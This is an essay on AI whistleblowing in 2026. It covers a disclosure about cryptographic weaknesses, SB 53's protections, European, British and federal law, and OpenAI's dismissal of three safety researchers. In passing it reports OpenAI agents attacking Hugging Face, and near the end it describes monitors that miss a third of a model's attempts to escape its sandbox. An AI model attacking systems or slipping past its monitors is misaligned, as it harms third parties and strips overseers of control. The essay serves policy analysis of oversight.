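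The public heard about all this in one confusing week, which Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe in *The world is not ending*. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on some post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. On Wednesday, the NSA called for organisations to upgrade their encryption much faster, citing private disclosures from AI companies, and eight technology companies backed the call. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was. Bitcoin plunged, and a US official told people they didn't need to hoard food.

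On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses promptly to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The findings did not affect the official post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat. The companies had restricted access to them and were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. The statement doesn't name the vulnerable systems or mention a request to pause.

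The warning is fairly good. It tells organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, and the companies have directly informed an agency able to judge the mathematics. They also plan to make the move themselves. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that they are bringing forward the upgrade of their own systems, which had been several years away. A company that hurries through an expensive upgrade gives outsiders some reason to believe what it says about the danger.

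But the public can't judge how urgent the work is. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that no catastrophe is imminent, though outsiders have to accept that on trust. Because the companies withheld the dates, nobody else can work out how much of the delay since the summer was necessary. Organisations that take years to change their encryption lost months, although they could already have started, since the US standards body NIST published its main post-quantum standards in 2024.

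Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, objected to one part of the government's approach. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when people need time to respond, but she distinguishes this from slowing the research itself. Cryptography became strong through decades of open scrutiny, she argues, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause by careful researchers would not stop an adversary from finding the same thing. Her article appeared the day before the joint statement, which cites it. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

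She seems right that keeping a result secret and halting the work need separate justifications. Her argument is less persuasive about theft. The officials feared that China would get the work from the companies rather than repeat it, and a pause does guard against that, since research that nobody has done cannot be stolen. But tighter security, if it is good enough, would address the same fear with fewer drawbacks.

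In the 1980s Goldwasser helped invent zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Cryptography is unusually suited to this kind of evidence. A company could also solve a hard public puzzle to prove its ability without explaining its method. An evaluator who wants to show that a company's monitors are poor has no equivalent proof and has to find someone trustworthy to examine the records.

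An employee at either company who knew of the weaknesses in the summer probably had no duty to go to the press. Her employer had already told people who could check the findings and act on them, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. She would have had more reason to speak if the government had known about the weaknesses and done nothing for years.

### Who can check a warning, and who can act on it

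| Recipient | What it can check | What it can do | Protection for telling it, under California law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and the board | Everything, including by repeating the test | Delay the release, fix the model, warn defenders | Yes, for some employees and dangers |
| The state attorney general and federal agencies | A lot, if the agency has technical staff | From a private question to holding back a model | Yes, on the same conditions |
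| Outside evaluators | A lot, if the company gives them access | Publish an opinion | None written for this |
| Legislators | Little without help, but they can call witnesses | Hold hearings and change the law | Unclear |
| The public | Almost nothing | Protect themselves and put pressure on the company | None |

Managers are the obvious people to tell first, since they already know the test exists and can respond within days. But they also have the strongest motive to play a danger down. The board is under less pressure to do so but usually responds more slowly.

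Regulators vary in their power to act on a warning. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis published by LawAI in early 2026, found that California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, had no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The state attorney general had no clear mandate to intervene unless someone had broken the law, and no federal authority had established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The finding about federal authority is now out of date in practice. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA examines unreleased ones more thoroughly than people knew. The NSA does this largely in secret, so an employee who reported a danger to a federal agency might never find out what came of the report.

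Congress may give the government clearer powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills, none of them law, that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. One of the bills, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. An employee could then raise a concern with an official who had already run the same tests.

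Outside evaluators such as METR often have the best mixture of skill and independence, but they see only what a company lets them see. They can't compel the company to act, and their agreements with it may stop them from publishing. Legislators usually lack the expertise to tell a sound hacking test from a faulty one, but they have legal authority and can make a warning public. William Saunders's Senate testimony in 2024, for example, put claims about OpenAI's security on the public record, which an internal memo would not have done.

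A public warning reaches criminals who want the details as well as hospitals that need it, and it is hard to correct afterwards. Its great advantage is that it puts pressure on the company. OpenAI, for example, dropped its threat to cancel departing employees' equity the day after the press reported it.

### What SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is the first place for an employee in California to look. It became law that September and applies to companies that train very large models. It gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone. LawAI points out that a court could read this definition to include anyone who works on information security, or only part of a safety team. An evaluator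 who tests for dangerous abilities would very probably qualify.

The law does not protect contractors, although companies often hire them to attack and test models. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, legislators removed contractors from an earlier version of the bill. The law does not protect staff of outside testing organisations either.

A covered employee may report two things. One is a violation of the law's own requirements. The other is a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must also be one in which the model:

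- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

LawAI notes that, oddly, a danger of 49 deaths doesn't qualify, and neither do hundreds of deaths in separate incidents or a cyberattack of any size that a human directs. New York law, by contrast, can protect an employee who reports a significant danger to one person.

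The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but doesn't have to be right. She may tell the California attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or a covered colleague who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The company may not punish her or enforce a contract that forbids the report. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This matters because, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) observe in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, almost nobody can show that a dismissal like this was retaliation. They mention an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company denied any connection.

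Large companies must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. They must update an employee who files a report every month and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive it. If a company counts by calendar quarter and last shared reports in February, it could lawfully keep a report filed on 1 March from its directors until 30 June.

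Employees who are not covered can still report violations of law, and SB 53 added some new legal duties. A company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it does so in good faith and on reasonable grounds, and a large company must follow the safety framework it has published. So a billing engineer who learned that her employer had lied about a dangerous test result could report it to the attorney general with legal protection.

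The law makes little of this public. Companies send summaries of internal-use risk quarterly or on another reasonable schedule they choose, and only officials who need to know may see them. The summaries and employees' reports are exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their internal-use assessments, according to the Assembly's analysis. From 2027 the attorney general will publish anonymised information about employees' reports each year.

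San Francisco Public Press quotes a campaigner who was disappointed that legislators had "winnowed down" the protections to certain people and certain threats. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating against an employee, compared with up to $1 million for the other violations of SB 53. A lawsuit by the employee is probably the bigger deterrent.

Nothing in SB 53 protects a statement to a journalist or a post on social media.

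### Europe, Britain and Congress

In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened a tool that lets people who work with AI model providers report breaches of the EU's AI Act anonymously, in any official EU language. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered such reports, so member states must protect those who make them from retaliation. The protection extends to contractors, and to colleagues or relatives who might face retaliation because of the report.

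Unlike California's law, the directive protects some statements to the public. An employee may go public if she has reported to the authorities and they have taken no appropriate action in time, generally three months. She may also do so if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authorities would be unlikely to deal with the breach. In each case she must be revealing a breach of EU law, so the directive does not protect a truthful statement that a model is dangerous if no breach is involved. Someone employed in California could probably use the reporting tool, but European rules would do little to protect her job.

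British law fits AI dangers better, which matters because Google DeepMind is based in London. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe that somebody's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken a law. It can protect a disclosure to the press, but only under strict conditions, including that the worker is not acting for personal gain and that going to the press is reasonable in the circumstances.

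The United States has no comparable federal law covering AI employees. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would fill part of the gap. Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the Senate sent it to its committee on health, education, labor and pensions. The bill had not advanced by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports a letter of support from 22 groups.

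The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. They could tell Congress, the Justice Department or their employer. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back and double her lost pay. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and also covered contractors. Sayidali and colleagues, writing in August, thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

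They also find it unclear whether existing law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and told a government body. SB 53 covers that type of incident, a cyberattack by a model acting without oversight, but the employee would have had to expect more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The federal bill would have no such threshold, but like SB 53 it wouldn't cover disclosures to the press. Even if Congress passed it, an American employee who made a direct statement to the public would have no protection under a law written for AI dangers.

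### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three safety researchers. Its spokesperson told CBS News that they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and broken the company's trust (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) repeats a *Wall Street Journal* report that the researchers had shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports only that some of it may have gone there.

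Critics think OpenAI punished the people most likely to help outsiders check it. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) presents the case as a conflict between secrecy and independent testing, and Engadget summed up its story with "You can't make this stuff up." The dismissals came ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, when outside scrutiny of its safety work was clearly valuable.

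OpenAI's position seems reasonable, though. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research study the attack, so there was an approved way to share sensitive material with outside safety experts. A company that holds hazardous information, such as the cryptographic weaknesses, can't let each employee decide which outside groups are trustworthy, because a group with excellent motives may still have poor security.

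Which account is fairer depends on facts that remain unclear. The information might have been evidence of a danger, or ordinary research notes that the three wanted comments on. It is also unclear whether they had first raised a concern inside the company, whether anyone had approved earlier exchanges with the same organisation, and whether they saw themselves as warning anybody.

In a similar dispute in 2024, OpenAI and a researcher it had dismissed gave conflicting accounts of the reasons. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, and that nobody outside knew what they were supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shown three outside researchers a brainstorming document about safety and security for comment. He also believed that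 a memo he had sent to the board about weak security had counted against him. OpenAI said that his concerns had not led to his dismissal, and more than two years later outsiders still can't tell which account is right.

If the reports about October are correct, the researchers chose a recipient that SB 53 doesn't cover. If they had instead reported a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general or a federal agency, and met the law's conditions, OpenAI could not lawfully have fired them for it. The law protects reports to officials, even though an outside safety group might well have understood the information better than the attorney general's staff.

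### What the evaluator owes

The evaluator should tell her manager and the head of safety everything, in writing, on 1 or 2 March. She gives up almost nothing by doing this, and she reveals no secrets to anyone who isn't entitled to them. She should also ask who will warn the people who defend networks, and when, because if she reports only the score, they might not be warned in time.

If the company agrees to brief defenders itself, it needs to do so by 17 April. It could give them early access to the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or ask an outside evaluator to repeat the test and vouch for the result. Once she has checked that the briefing took place, she has met her duty to warn. The company's warning would be more credible than hers and would not involve publishing any transcripts.

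The company might instead refuse, or put her off. Outsiders would take longer than the company to believe her, so her own deadline is 18 March. She can't wait for the anonymous channel's first monthly update, which would not arrive until about 1 April. De George would want her to exhaust the internal routes before going public, but SB 53 doesn't require her to do so before reporting to an official. She could go to the attorney general's whistleblower hotline or to a federal body that tests models, such as CAISI, ideally after talking to a lawyer of her own.

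She would need to describe the result, the release date and the company's refusal, but she wouldn't need to bring files. Her right to report what she knows doesn't include a right to take documents. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal law, lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

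But her legal protection would be uncertain. The danger she has found is mostly that criminals will tell the model to attack hospitals, and LawAI reads SB 53 as excluding attacks that a human directs. She could argue that a model which breaks into a network alone, after one instruction, is acting without meaningful human oversight. She would also have to believe, with reasonable cause, that a single incident could injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. She would be better protected if the company had broken its published safety framework, because any employee may report that.

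Several braver acts would go beyond her duty. She could resign and describe her fears in general terms, as Coxon did, but that would give the hospital little it could use. She could pass the test files to an outside safety group without permission, but she would be risking her job over files an official could obtain lawfully. Publishing the transcripts would be harmful as well as unnecessary, because it would give criminals the instructions three months before they could buy the model.

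If both the company and the officials ignored her, a short public warning without the technical details would be defensible, because the danger could then outweigh her promise of confidentiality. But she would have no statutory protection, and her unsupported word would raise a careful listener's confidence in her claim to about 14% at most. Scanlon's principle would not require her to give the warning, since it requires no more than a moderate sacrifice.

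Things would be different if the company deleted her result and told customers the model was safe. She would then be reporting a false statement about risk, and if the risk met SB 53's definition of catastrophic, the law would protect her whether or not she counted as a covered employee. Davis's theory would also oblige her to speak in that case.

Her colleague on the monitoring team, who knows that the monitors miss a third of the model's attempts to leave its sandbox, has a simpler choice. SB 53 lists a model's escape from its developer's control as one of its dangers, so a report to an official would be easier to defend if he could point to harm on the scale the law requires. He has almost no reason to tell the public, who can't repair the monitors, and a good reason not to publish a list of the attempts that get through. The people who run the monitors need that list, and so does an evaluator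 cleared by the company to see it.
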